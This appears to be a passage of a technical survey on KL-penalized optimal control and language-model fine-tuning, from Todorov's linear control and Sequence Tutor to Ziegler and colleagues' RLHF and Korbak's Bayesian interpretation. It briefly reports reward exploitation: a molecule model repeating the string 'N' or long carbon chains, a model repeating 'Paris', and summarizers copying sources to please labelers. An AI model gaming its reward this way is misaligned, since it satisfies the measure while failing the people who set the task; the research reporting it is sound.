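Todorov showed that this form could also make conventional problems faster to solve. He approximated shortest paths by making the state cost so large that the KL cost hardly mattered. On a graph of 190,914 internet routers, the method was about five times as fast as dynamic programming, and rounding its answers down gave the exact path lengths. He also converted problems with a fixed set of actions into KL problems in which each action kept its original cost. On a machine-repair problem, the resulting policy was only 0.9% worse than the optimum, while a random policy was 64% worse. He had no theoretical bound on the conversion's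 error.

The equation is no longer linear if future costs are discounted, as they are in much of reinforcement learning, because it then contains a power of $z$.

### Whole paths

Multiplying the one-step probabilities along a path cancels all the intermediate desirabilities. For a path that ends at a goal, Todorov's result is

$$\pi^*(x_1,\dots,x_T \mid x_0) = \frac{1}{z(x_0)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(x_1,\dots,x_T \mid x_0)\, \exp\Big(-\sum_{t=0}^{T} q(x_t)\Big).$$

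This is the exponentiated-reward optimum for whole paths, where the reward is the negative of the total state cost. The starting state's desirability $z(x_0)$ serves as the partition function. It equals the average of the exponentiated negative cost over paths from the passive dynamics, so one can estimate it by running the uncontrolled system many times.

Hilbert Kappen had found a continuous-time version in 2005. His *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* showed that a logarithmic change of variable makes the control equation linear and turns the optimal cost into a log partition function, with noise in the role of temperature. In one example, a particle must pass through one of two slits, and the best controller steers between them until late, because the noise may well carry the particle to a slit without any control effort. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral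 Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) credits Itami with a related sampling method for noise-free problems in 2003.

Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, started from whole paths instead of single steps. The total cost is then a KL divergence from an unnormalized distribution, and the optimum follows directly. They called this result well known. Their contribution was to show that one can find the controller with approximation methods that statisticians had developed for large probability models. In one test, the task was to move a tower of blocks to a new position. When the first block could go left or right equally well, the optimal controller gave both moves equal probability.

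### Why text fits

It is a strong assumption that a machine's controller can choose any distribution over next states. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2010), in *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*, argue that this fails even in very simple cases. Suppose random noise with variance 1 disturbs an object's position at each step, and the cost is half the square of the next position. The KL-optimal distribution for the next position then has variance ½. Pushing the object can shift its average next position but cannot reduce the noise, so no policy produces that distribution. According to *Kullback-Leibler control for discrete-time nonlinear systems on continuous spaces* (2022), the assumption implies a noncausal controller, one that would have to respond to noise before it occurs.

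Todorov acknowledged a version of this limitation, in which the controls and the noise must be able to cause the same transitions. This requirement rules out systems with disturbances that the controls cannot counteract. In continuous time the controller needs less freedom, because shifting the average of the noise is enough, but the control cost must still be low in directions with a lot of noise and high in directions with little.

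Text generation exactly satisfies the assumption that the controller can choose any distribution over the possible next states. Appending a token determines the next state, and different tokens lead to different states, so a distribution over tokens is also a distribution over next states. A language model can give its vocabulary any distribution. The passive dynamics correspond to the pretrained model's next-token distribution. Each token adds a KL penalty, and the expected sum of these penalties is the KL divergence between the controlled and pretrained models' distributions over whole texts.

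The computational advantage does not carry over to text, however. The linear system has one unknown for every possible partial text, and GPT-2's vocabulary allows more than two billion texts of two tokens. The optimal policy therefore has the same form, but the value function requires a learned approximation.

### Ψ-learning and G-learning

Two earlier algorithms learn such a value function from experience. Both modify Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term value $Q(x,y)$ of each action. Q-learning repeatedly moves its estimate toward the immediate reward plus the highest estimated value in the next state.

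Rawlik and colleagues' Ψ-learning replaces that maximum with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. $\Psi(x,y)$ includes the log-probability of the action under the previous policy, and the new policy is proportional to $\exp(\Psi(x,y))$. The reference policy changes with every update, as in relative entropy policy search. Rawlik and colleagues conjectured that the policy converges to an optimal one, with $\Psi$ falling to minus infinity for every suboptimal action.

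Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, used a fixed reference for a different purpose, to reduce overestimation in Q-learning. When Q-learning's estimates are noisy, the action with the highest estimate is often one whose value has been overestimated. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher of the two estimates averages 0.5. The soft value with a uniform reference and $\beta = 1$ averages only 0.22, because it gives less weight to the higher estimate.

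Their G-learning therefore penalizes divergence from a simple policy, which was uniform in their experiments, and weakens the penalty as the estimates improve. In the present notation, $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, where the method becomes ordinary Q-learning. Fox and colleagues proved that if the current estimates are unbiased, some intermediate weight always gives an unbiased update, although the proof does not identify that weight. They also noted that the reference policy could express soft knowledge, such as that walking into a wall is usually a bad idea, and warned that an incorrect reference could slow learning. The penalty was a temporary aid, since the final policy was supposed to maximize reward alone.

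### Sequence Tutor

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017; first posted in November 2016) kept a pretrained network as a fixed reference throughout reinforcement learning. Earlier projects had used pretraining only as a starting point, which reinforcement learning then overwrote. The network was an LSTM, a recurrent network that was standard for sequences before transformers. It had learned to predict the next note of a melody, but the melodies it generated wandered and kept repeating the same note. Jaques and colleagues wanted to teach it some music theory without erasing what it had learned from real songs.

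They wrote the objective for a whole sequence as expected reward divided by a constant $c$, minus the KL divergence from the pretrained network. Their $c$ is $\beta$, so this is the usual objective divided by $\beta$. To derive the updates, let $x$ be the sequence so far, $y$ the next token, and $x'$ the sequence with $y$ added. Let $V(x)$ be the highest value of the objective that the rest of the sequence can achieve, again in units of $\beta$. At each step, the best policy maximizes

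$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} + \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x) + V(x')\right].$$

Only one term in the brackets depends on the policy. Collecting the others into

$$\Psi(x,y) = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} + \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + V(x')$$

leaves the sum of $\pi(y \mid x)\,[\Psi(x,y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)]$. This is the one-input problem with $\Psi$ as the reward, a uniform reference and a penalty weight of 1, up to a constant. The solution is

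$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\Psi(x,y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\Psi(x,y'))}, \qquad V(x) = \log \sum_{y} \exp(\Psi(x,y)).$$

The policy is thus a softmax over the value function. Language models already use softmax to turn their raw token scores into probabilities. A network that outputs $\Psi$ needs no second network to choose tokens, because its scores define the policy directly.

Substituting the formula for $V$ at the next state gives the Ψ update:

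$$\Psi(x,y) \leftarrow \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} + \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log \sum_{y'} \exp(\Psi(x',y')).$$

Training moves the network's estimate on the left toward the value on the right, which comes from a slowly changing copy of the network.

The G update comes from writing $\Psi(x,y) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + G(x,y)$. The log-probability cancels from both sides, which leaves

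$$G(x,y) \leftarrow \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} + \log \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x')\exp(G(x',y')), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(G(x,y)).$$

The G policy is the exponentiated-reward optimum for a single token, with $\beta G$ as the reward. It requires the frozen network at generation time, whereas $\Psi$ includes the reference in its scores. The two updates lead to the same policy when solved exactly.

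Jaques and colleagues also tried a simpler method, ordinary Q-learning with $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ added to the scaled reward. This objective leaves out the entropy part of the KL divergence, so the optimal policy always picks the token with the highest value. They still sampled from a softmax over the learned values to get some variety.

All three methods discounted future rewards. For melodies the discount factor was 0.5, so a reward four notes ahead counted for a sixteenth of its value. The trained policies therefore approximate the solution to a discounted version of the KL-penalized problem, and the closed form for whole sequences does not describe them exactly.

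### Melodies and molecules

For the music experiment, Jaques and colleagues extracted melodies from 30,000 songs and trained an LSTM with 100 cells on them. The rewards came from hand-written rules based on a composition textbook. The rules rewarded staying in key, starting on the tonic (the home note of the key), resolving large leaps and repeating short motifs, and subtracted 100 for each excessively repeated note. Each method generated 100,000 melodies for testing, with $\beta = 0.5$.

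| Measure | Pretrained | Ψ | G | Q with log prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excessively repeated notes | 63.3% | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.0% |
| Notes not in key | 0.1% | 0.6% | 28.7% | 1.0% |
| Melodies starting on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.7% | 0.0% | 28.8% |
| Large leaps resolved | 77.2% | 90.0% | 52.2% | 91.1% |
| Melodies with a unique highest note | 64.7% | 59.4% | 37.1% | 56.4% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 73.8% | 69.3% | 75.7% |

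All three methods almost eliminated repetition. The size of the reward strongly affected what the networks learned. For example, a unique highest or lowest note earned only 3 points, given at the end of the melody, and melodies with a unique highest note became less common.

The G method did worse on most of the rules, although its melodies stayed the most probable under the pretrained network. Jaques and colleagues suggested that this was because it mixes the pretrained probabilities, which favor repeated notes, directly into every choice. But the exact optimum is the same for Ψ-learning, so the difference must come from how well each network learned its function, not from the objective.

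A fourth network, trained on the rules alone, shows how much the reference preserved. By the end of training, its notes had an average log-probability of −3.65 under the pretrained network, about what random choice among the 38 possible actions would give. The three methods that used the reference stayed above this level throughout three million training steps.

Listeners on Amazon's Mechanical Turk then compared pairs of melodies, giving 192 ratings. They rated the melodies from all three methods significantly higher than those from the pretrained network, and preferred the Q and Ψ melodies to the G ones. They showed no significant preference between Q and Ψ, so the ratings give no evidence that the entropy part of the KL penalty improved the music. Listeners did not rate melodies from the network trained on the rules alone, so the ratings support adding rules to a pretrained model but do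 not test whether keeping the model close to its reference makes the melodies better to listeners.

The second experiment applied Ψ-learning to molecules, which can be written as strings of characters. Only 30.3% of the strings generated by a pretrained LSTM described valid molecules. Sequence Tutor raised this to 35.8%. It also produced molecules that scored as easier to synthesize, and doubled the average score on a solubility measure relevant to drugs. But a broader drug-likeness score fell from 0.678 to 0.417, because the trained model tended to generate simple molecules with many carbon atoms.

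The model could also exploit the reward for molecules by producing the one-letter molecule N over and over, or long chains of carbon with unrealistically high solubility scores. Jaques and colleagues prevented this by penalizing strings that were shorter, or had longer runs of carbon, than any in the training data.

### Dialogue and implicit preferences

In 2019, Jaques and a partly different team moved from hand-written rules to signals from people in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. Ziegler and colleagues describe this work as applying the modified Q-learning methods of Sequence Tutor to dialogue. The preferences were implicit because users simply chatted, and the researchers computed rewards from conversational cues such as positive sentiment and laughter.

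Training used a fixed collection of recorded conversations, so the model could not test new replies on people. The KL penalty is especially useful here because a policy that stays close to a pretrained dialogue model has fewer chances to exploit errors in the value estimates. A 2020 follow-up, *Human-Centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested the approach with ratings from 80 users and reported significant improvements over existing offline methods. In both papers, researchers had to decide which cues counted as approval and how much weight to give each.

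### GPT-2 and four-way choices

Ziegler and colleagues collected preferences directly from people. They used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and cited the papers by Jaques and colleagues as the basis for their KL penalty. Labelers picked the best of four outputs for each prompt. Showing four at once made better use of the time spent reading the prompt.

The reward model treats the choice as a softmax over rewards. The probability that a labeler picks output $y_b$ is

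$$p(b \mid x, y_0,\dots,y_3) = \frac{\exp(r(x,y_b))}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} \exp(r(x,y_i))}.$$

With two outputs, this is the Bradley–Terry model. If one of the four outputs has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, the predicted probability that labelers pick it is 48%. Training maximizes the average logarithm of this probability over the recorded choices. The paper presents that average as a loss but omits the necessary minus sign. As with pairwise comparisons, adding the same amount to all four rewards doesn't change the probabilities.

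The reward model started from the language model's weights, with a new final layer to produce the score. PPO then trained a separate copy of the language model to maximize the score minus the KL penalty. When Ziegler and colleagues set a target for the divergence, the controller could change $\beta$ by at most 2% per update. This method trains the policy directly, whereas Sequence Tutor derived its token scores from an equation for a value function.

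For the style tasks, the KL penalty also helped define the task. Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers only which continuation of a book excerpt was the most positive or vividly descriptive, and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Labelers preferred the model trained with 5,000 four-way choices over the original model in 88% of comparisons for positive text and 86% for descriptive text. They also preferred it 77% of the time over a model trained on a sentiment classifier's scores. Using 20,000 choices brought no clear improvement.

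For summarization, models trained on 60,000 labeler choices learned to copy. In their summaries, 71% of sentences for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles came straight from the source. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news, but they liked the first three sentences of the source about as much as the models' summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. The KL penalty cannot correct this problem, because the copied sentences are ordinary, fluent text.

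The judgments were noisy as well. When the researchers labeled the same examples, they agreed on the best of four outputs about 60% of the time. Paid labelers agreed with one another 38% of the time on positive text and 46% on Reddit summaries. Random choice would give 25%.

As the policy moved away from the original model, the researchers also collected new preference labels on its outputs and retrained the reward model to keep it accurate. This helped with summarization but made little difference to the style tasks. It also made the software complicated and the labels hard to check, so they recommended collecting data in larger batches instead.

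### The optimum as a yardstick

Before using human labels, Ziegler and colleagues tested their method on a task with a known reward. They used a smaller GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and took the reward $r_s$ from the classifier trained on Amazon reviews. A simulated labeler always picked the continuation with the highest $r_s$. Training on 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices worked almost as well as training on $r_s$ directly.

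A known reward also has a known optimum. The paper gives it as

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r_s(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\rho$ is the original language model, or $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The proportionality sign leaves the partition function implicit. Here $r_s$ is the logarithm of the odds that the text is positive, so with $\beta = 1$ the exponential is simply those odds. A continuation that the classifier considers 90% likely to be positive gets a weight of 9, and one at 50% gets a weight of 1.

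To estimate how much reward this policy would earn, they drew many continuations $y_1,\dots,y_n$ from $\rho$ and reweighted them:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{opt}}}[r_s(x,y)] \approx \frac{\sum_i w_i\, r_s(x,y_i)}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = e^{r_s(x,y_i)/\beta}.$$

The same samples can also be used to estimate the policy's divergence from the original model, which is the policy's expected reward divided by $\beta$, minus $\log Z(x)$. The average weight estimates $Z(x)$. Repeating the calculation for different values of $\beta$ gives a curve of the highest expected reward possible at each divergence, and any trained policy must lie on or below it.

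Ziegler and colleagues plotted their PPO-trained policies against this curve. They described the gap after two million continuations as significant but gave no figure for it in the text. The comparison is useful because a policy below the curve has not finished optimizing, whatever the quality of the reward, while any bad text from a policy on the curve is due to the reward or the choice of $\beta$.

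The curve stops at moderate divergences because sampling beyond them required too much compute. The PPO policies reached higher divergences and continued to gain reward, but there is no curve to compare them with in that range.

This paper used the formula only as a benchmark, not to train any models. Its experiments with human labels used a reward model and PPO, without the formula. Later RLHF papers, including the 2020 summarization work and InstructGPT, kept the KL penalty and PPO.

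## Distribution matching and the Bayesian reading of KL-penalized fine-tuning

Ziegler and colleagues used the exponentiated-reward optimum only to check how well PPO had worked. Other researchers started from that optimum and used distribution matching, which means specifying a target distribution over outputs and then training a model to fit it. Tomasz Korbak and two groups of co-authors applied this idea to KL-penalized fine-tuning in two 2022 papers. In one, Korbak and his co-authors argued that such training is Bayesian inference and that reinforcement learning is the wrong way to think about it.

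### Targets built around a correct answer

In machine translation and speech recognition, each training input comes with a correct output $y^*$. Ordinary maximum-likelihood training raises the probability of $y^*$ and treats all other outputs as equally wrong, so a translation with one bad word counts the same as gibberish. Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, replaced the single correct output with a distribution around it:

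$$q(y \mid y^*) = \frac{\exp(r(y,y^*)/\beta)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(r(y',y^*)/\beta)}.$$

The reward $r(y,y^*)$ is the negative edit distance, where edit distance is the minimum number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn $y$ into $y^*$. With a uniform reference, the optimal distribution over $y$ is proportional to the exponentiated reward.

Their method, reward-augmented maximum likelihood (RAML), draws an output from $q$ and trains the model on it as if it were the correct one. This minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi)$, whereas reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q)$. Reinforcement learning samples from the model, which keeps changing and at first rarely produces anything good. RAML can start training from random weights because $q$ is fixed and does not depend on the model.

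Sampling from $q$ is easy because all outputs at the same distance have the same weight. The algorithm first picks a distance and then picks random edits. A sentence of $m$ tokens has about $(2m+1)v$ neighbors at distance 1, where $v$ is the vocabulary size. With 10 tokens and a vocabulary of 60 speech sounds, there are 1,260 neighbors. At $\beta = 0.2$, each neighbor has less than 1% of the correct output's weight, but all of them together have 8.5 times its weight. The correct output may therefore seldom appear in training. Norouzi and colleagues found, to their surprise, that such settings worked best. RAML outperformed ordinary maximum likelihood on both speech recognition and translation.

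*Softmax Q-Distribution Estimation for Structured Prediction* (2017) criticized the exponential target as a little-studied heuristic. If the data contain several correct outputs for one input, RAML fits the average of the distributions around them, and the most probable output under that average may not have the highest expected reward. The paper proposed a different target that leads to the best decision in the limit of infinite data.

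### Targets built from a pretrained model

Open-ended text has no correct answer to build a target around, but a pretrained model can take its place. Muhammad Khalifa, Hady Elsahar and Marc Dymetman did this in 2021 with generation with distributional control (GDC). The user specifies some features of a text, such as $\phi(y) = 1$ if it mentions a woman and 0 otherwise, and the average that each feature should have across many generated texts. The target $p$ is the distribution that meets these requirements with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, give its form for tasks without prompts:

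$$P(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \phi_i(y)\Big), \qquad p(y) = \frac{P(y)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y P(y).$$

The sum $\sum_i \lambda_i \phi_i$ takes the place of $r/\beta$. In GDC, the user chooses the average of each feature $\phi_i$ and an optimizer finds the weights $\lambda_i$, whereas in KL-penalized training the user chooses the reward and $\beta$, which determine the averages.

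Suppose 10% of the reference model's texts mention a woman and the user wants 50%. The odds have to rise from 1:9 to 1:1, so $e^\lambda = 9$ and $\lambda \approx 2.2$. Relative probabilities stay the same among texts that mention a woman and among those that don't.

If every text must satisfy a requirement, $\lambda$ grows without limit and $p$ becomes the reference model restricted to texts that satisfy it. For those texts, $p(x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)/Z$, where $Z$ is the probability that a text sampled from the reference model satisfies the requirement, so $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\log Z$. In one experiment, about 6% of GPT-2's texts contained a word from a list of science terms, which gives a KL divergence of about 2.8 nats.

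### Fitting the policy and estimating Z

Computing $P(y)$ for a finished text is easy, but sampling from $p$ is not. Distributional policy gradients (DPG), a method that Parshakova and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains a policy to do so by minimizing the forward divergence:

$$-\nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y p(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{P(y)}{\pi(y)}\, \nabla \log \pi(y)\right].$$

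The policy generates texts, and training raises each text's log-probability in proportion to the weight $P(y)/\pi(y)$. Weighted regression needs the same weights when it keeps the original reference but samples from a newer policy. A more stable version samples from a separate model $q$, which starts as a copy of the reference, and uses the weights $P(y)/q(y)$. A copy of the policy replaces $q$ whenever the policy gets closer to the target than $q$ is.

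To measure these distances, the method needs $Z$, and the same weights provide an estimate:

$$Z = \sum_y q(y)\, \frac{P(y)}{q(y)} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{P(y)}{q(y)}\right].$$

This technique is called importance sampling. The average weight is an unbiased estimate of $Z$ as long as $q$ can produce every text that the target can. Since $Z$ does not change as the policy learns, estimates from different rounds can be pooled. They also become more precise as $q$ approaches $p$. If the two were equal, every weight would be exactly $Z$ and a single sample would be enough. Given $Z$, the distance to the target is

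$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi) = -\log Z + \frac{1}{Z}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{P(y)}{q(y)} \log \frac{P(y)}{\pi(y)}\right].$$

With prompts, each prompt has its own $Z(x)$, so this becomes more expensive.

### Reward maximization compared with distribution matching

In June 2022, Korbak and colleagues compared this approach with reinforcement learning. They proved that KL-penalized training is also distribution matching, because it minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. They noted that its target, $\pi^*$, is only implicit and depends on a coefficient $\beta$ "without a clear meaning". In a footnote, they added that Ziegler and colleagues had mentioned this optimal policy without a reference or derivation.

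The converse fails. A DPG update looks like a reinforcement learning update with $P(y)/\pi(y)$ as the reward, but this reward depends on the policy, so the derivative of its average has a second term that the DPG update omits. Maximizing that average would be pointless anyway, because it equals $\sum_y P(y) = Z$ for every policy that can produce all the target's texts. The KL-penalized reward also depends on the policy, but its extra term averages to zero.

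Korbak and colleagues also argued that reward maximization cannot express a requirement such as "half of all texts mention a woman", because a reward scores one text at a time. The requirement does have to be specified over the whole distribution, but once $\lambda$ is known, $\lambda\phi(y)$ is an ordinary reward, and the KL-penalized optimum with $\beta = 1$ is exactly GDC's target.

The similarity between the updates let them borrow a technique from reinforcement learning. Policy-gradient methods usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, to make the gradient less noisy without changing its average. For DPG, the average of the weights is $Z$, so the update becomes

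$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\left(\frac{P(y)}{\pi(y)} - Z\right) \nabla \log \pi(y)\right].$$

The baseline makes the weight negative whenever $\pi(y) > p(y)$, whereas without it no weight is negative, as in weighted regression. At the solution, all the weights are zero, so the noise disappears. The baseline also stays the same throughout training, unlike an average reward.

They tested the change on ten tasks with GPT-2 models of 117 million parameters, generating texts of 40 tokens. Each cell of the table gives the share of texts that met a requirement and the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ in nats. The target share was 100% in each case.

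| Method | Contains "amazing" | Contains a science word | Positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 0%, 0 | 6%, 0 | 17%, 0.01 |
| Reward only | 100%, 78.4 | 100%, 66.7 | 100%, 80.1 |
| Reward with KL penalty | 82%, 5.9 | 100%, 5.9 | 98%, 6.0 |
| GDC | 65%, 5.1 | 52%, 2.9 | 59%, 1.9 |
| GDC with baseline | 69%, 4.7 | 54%, 2.1 | 60%, 1.9 |

Training on reward alone met every requirement but ruined the text, which in the first task kept repeating "amazing". On that task, with 256 texts per batch, GDC reached a 50% success rate after a million samples with the baseline and never reached it without. Across the ten tasks, the baseline improved the success rate in seven and reduced the divergence from GPT-2 in all ten. The paper's table shows that it also brought the policy closer to the target in nine tasks, not all ten as the caption states. In the other, a task about sports, the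 divergence from the target rose from 0.24 to 0.87.

The comparison with the KL penalty is harder to interpret because it tests particular settings more than the objectives themselves. Korbak and colleagues conclude that GDC preserves the original model better, but their KL-penalized runs used a controller with a target of 6 nats on every task. For science words, a perfect policy needs only 2.8 nats, so the controller allowed far more movement than necessary. GDC also moved further than necessary, since its 54% success rate is possible at 0.86 nats.

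Some of the estimated distances to the target also cannot be right. On the rare word "WikiLeaks", the KL-penalized policy succeeded 68% of the time, which implies a forward divergence of at least 0.39 nats from a target that always succeeds, but the reported value is 0.00. Importance sampling can fail this way when the samples miss most of the texts that are likely under the target.

### The optimum as a posterior

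Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley had made the Bayesian argument a month earlier, in a May 2022 paper. They begin with the collapse that occurs without a KL penalty, which they regard as a flaw because a language model is supposed to represent a varied distribution of texts.

The version of *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, illustrates collapse with a model that earned a reward of 1 for any text containing "Paris". It reports that the model came to repeat the word as often as possible. This example does not quite support the argument, because every text containing "Paris" earns the same reward, so a policy that wrote varied texts about Paris would be just as optimal. The training process caused the repetition, and the objective did not prevent it.

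With the penalty, the optimum has the form of Bayes's theorem. Let $O$ be the event that a text is "optimal", and suppose that the reward is never positive, so that $\exp(r(y))$ can serve as a probability. Setting $p(O \mid y) = \exp(r(y))$ and using the pretrained model as the prior gives

$$p(y \mid O) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp(r(y))}{Z}, \qquad Z = p(O),$$

which is $\pi^*$ with $\beta = 1$. The reward supplies the evidence and $\pi^*$ is the posterior.

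For example, let the reward be the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. Suppose the reference model writes text A 70% of the time and text B 30% of the time, and A has a 20% chance of being inoffensive while B has a 90% chance. Then $Z = 0.14 + 0.27 = 0.41$, the probability that a random text is inoffensive, and the posterior probability of B is $0.27/0.41$, or 66%. With $\beta = 0.5$, the likelihoods are squared, as if two independent judges had approved the text, and the probability of B rises to 90%.

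Training a network to approximate this posterior is variational inference, a standard method that searches a restricted family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior. It works by maximizing a lower bound on the log-probability of the evidence:

$$\log p(O) = \log \sum_y \pi(y)\, \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)}}{\pi(y)} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

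The inequality is Jensen's, and the right-hand side is the KL-penalized objective.

### Choosing a target and approximating it

For Korbak and colleagues, this interpretation is useful mainly because it separates the choice of which distribution the model should have from the choice of how to approximate it. An exponentiated reward is only one possible target. If a chatbot must never curse, for example, the target can be the reference model restricted to texts without curses.

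One can approximate any of these targets by fine-tuning the original model or by changing how it generates text, most simply with rejection sampling. Methods of the second kind are slow, but they let researchers test a target before training a model. Better optimization will not help if careful sampling from the target produces bad text. If the samples are good but the trained model's text is not, the problem is in the training rather than the target.

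They also argue that reinforcement learning is not an adequate framework for fine-tuning language models. Maximizing reward without minimizing a divergence causes degeneration, while GDC minimizes a divergence without reinforcement learning and works well. They conclude that KL-penalized training works because it minimizes a divergence, and that "reinforcement learning" is just another description that happens to fit.

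The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the mathematics. GDC met its requirements only about half to three-quarters of the time in the six tasks where the target was 100%, and the June 2022 paper improved it with a technique from reinforcement learning. Some developers of reasoning models have since dropped the KL penalty without the collapse the argument implies, at least where a program checks the answers. Since the two descriptions have the same objective, choosing between them can affect only what researchers think to try, not the result of training.

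### How much is Bayesian about it

The equivalence predates Korbak and colleagues, who derive it from control as inference, a framework that treats good behavior as an observation and infers the actions that would explain it. They cite Sergey Levine's 2018 tutorial for the framework, whose roots go back at least to Dayan and Hinton. Korbak and colleagues' contribution was to apply it to language models. In the best-known control-as-inference algorithms, such as soft actor-critic, the prior is uniform and the target for each state changes as the value estimates improve. In language-model fine-tuning, the prior is a pretrained model that already contains most of the knowledge, and the target is a fixed distribution over whole texts.

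It is also doubtful that $\exp(r/\beta)$ is evidence in the usual sense. If rewards are bounded, subtracting a constant can ensure that they are never positive. This leaves $\pi^*$ unchanged but changes $Z$, so $p(O)$ no longer has a definite meaning. In RLHF, people observe that one text beat another, but nobody observes the event $O$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the likelihood that $y$ beats $y_0$ is $\sigma(r(y) - r(y_0))$, which levels off at 1, whereas the exponential keeps growing. Compared with a text that ties with $y_0$, a text whose reward is 5 points higher is about twice as likely to win, but with $\beta = 1$ its exponentiated reward is 148 times as large. The two agree only when $y_0$ is much better than the texts under comparison.

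A Bayesian posterior normally narrows as evidence accumulates. Here the width depends on $\beta$, and collecting twice as many comparisons for the reward model does not change $\beta$. The paper acknowledges that its perspective gives little guidance on choosing settings such as $\beta$.

It also concedes that the Bayesian view does not explain a regularity that Yuntao Bai and colleagues found in 2022. During their RLHF training, expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. The closed form does suggest part of an explanation. If rewards under the reference are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, then

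$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \frac{s^2}{\beta}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{s^2}{2\beta^2},$$

so the gain in reward is $s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. This describes a series of optimal policies with different values of $\beta$. Bai and colleagues measured the intermediate policies of training runs, which have no obvious reason to follow the same curve.

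### Objections on the Alignment Forum

One commenter on the forum version accepted the distinction between target and approximation but thought that a policy often should become deterministic, because the best action is not random. The commenter argued that if a user wants ten different answers, the reward should include variety directly, and called using closeness to web text for this purpose "more of a hack". The commenter thought the KL term was mainly useful for sustaining exploration and preventing the policy from changing faster than the reward model could follow.

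Another participant disagreed, arguing that people may never be able to give reliable feedback on complex questions, such as whether a model is telling the truth. In that case, staying close to existing data protects against optimizing for bad feedback. It is also the right goal for a model meant to predict the world accurately, because the KL-penalized optimum is the original predictor conditioned on further information.

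Jacob Hilton objected on practical grounds. He argued that fine-tuning at the time changed models only slightly, so any method that raised the reward while limiting change could probably be made to work. Even PPO without the KL term could work if suitably tuned. If training went much further, it would involve a trade-off between exploration and exploitation, and the reinforcement learning perspective might help again.

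A further objection was that models that use search engines or hold conversations act on an environment, so they need to make good decisions rather than reproduce a distribution of texts faithfully. The reply granted much of this and described the disagreement as philosophical. Staying close to the original distribution may be valuable in itself for a conversational source of knowledge, but it may have only instrumental value if language training is just a step towards building a decision-maker. The commenter answered that the paper had never properly justified treating collapse as bad, because collapsing onto the best output may not be a failure, even though collapsing onto a bad one clearly is.

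When the environment is random, multiplying the probability of a whole episode by its exponentiated reward favors lucky episodes. A policy trained on this target would therefore have the same bias toward risk as relative entropy policy search with single samples.

Korbak developed the case for the prior in his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024). He argues that we can never be certain of having the right reward function, and that human text carries much implicit information about what people want. Staying close to it may also keep a model's behavior understandable. The argument is plausible, but its strength depends on the quality of the prior, and Korbak acknowledges that web text also contains human biases and falsehoods.

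### From the optimum to trained models

Korbak also separates a theorem from an empirical claim. The theorem is that the exact optimum of RLHF is a conditioned version of the base model. The empirical claim, called the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, is that this is the best way to understand the models RLHF produces in practice. The theorem does not establish the hypothesis, because real training stops early and a network may reach a high reward in other ways.

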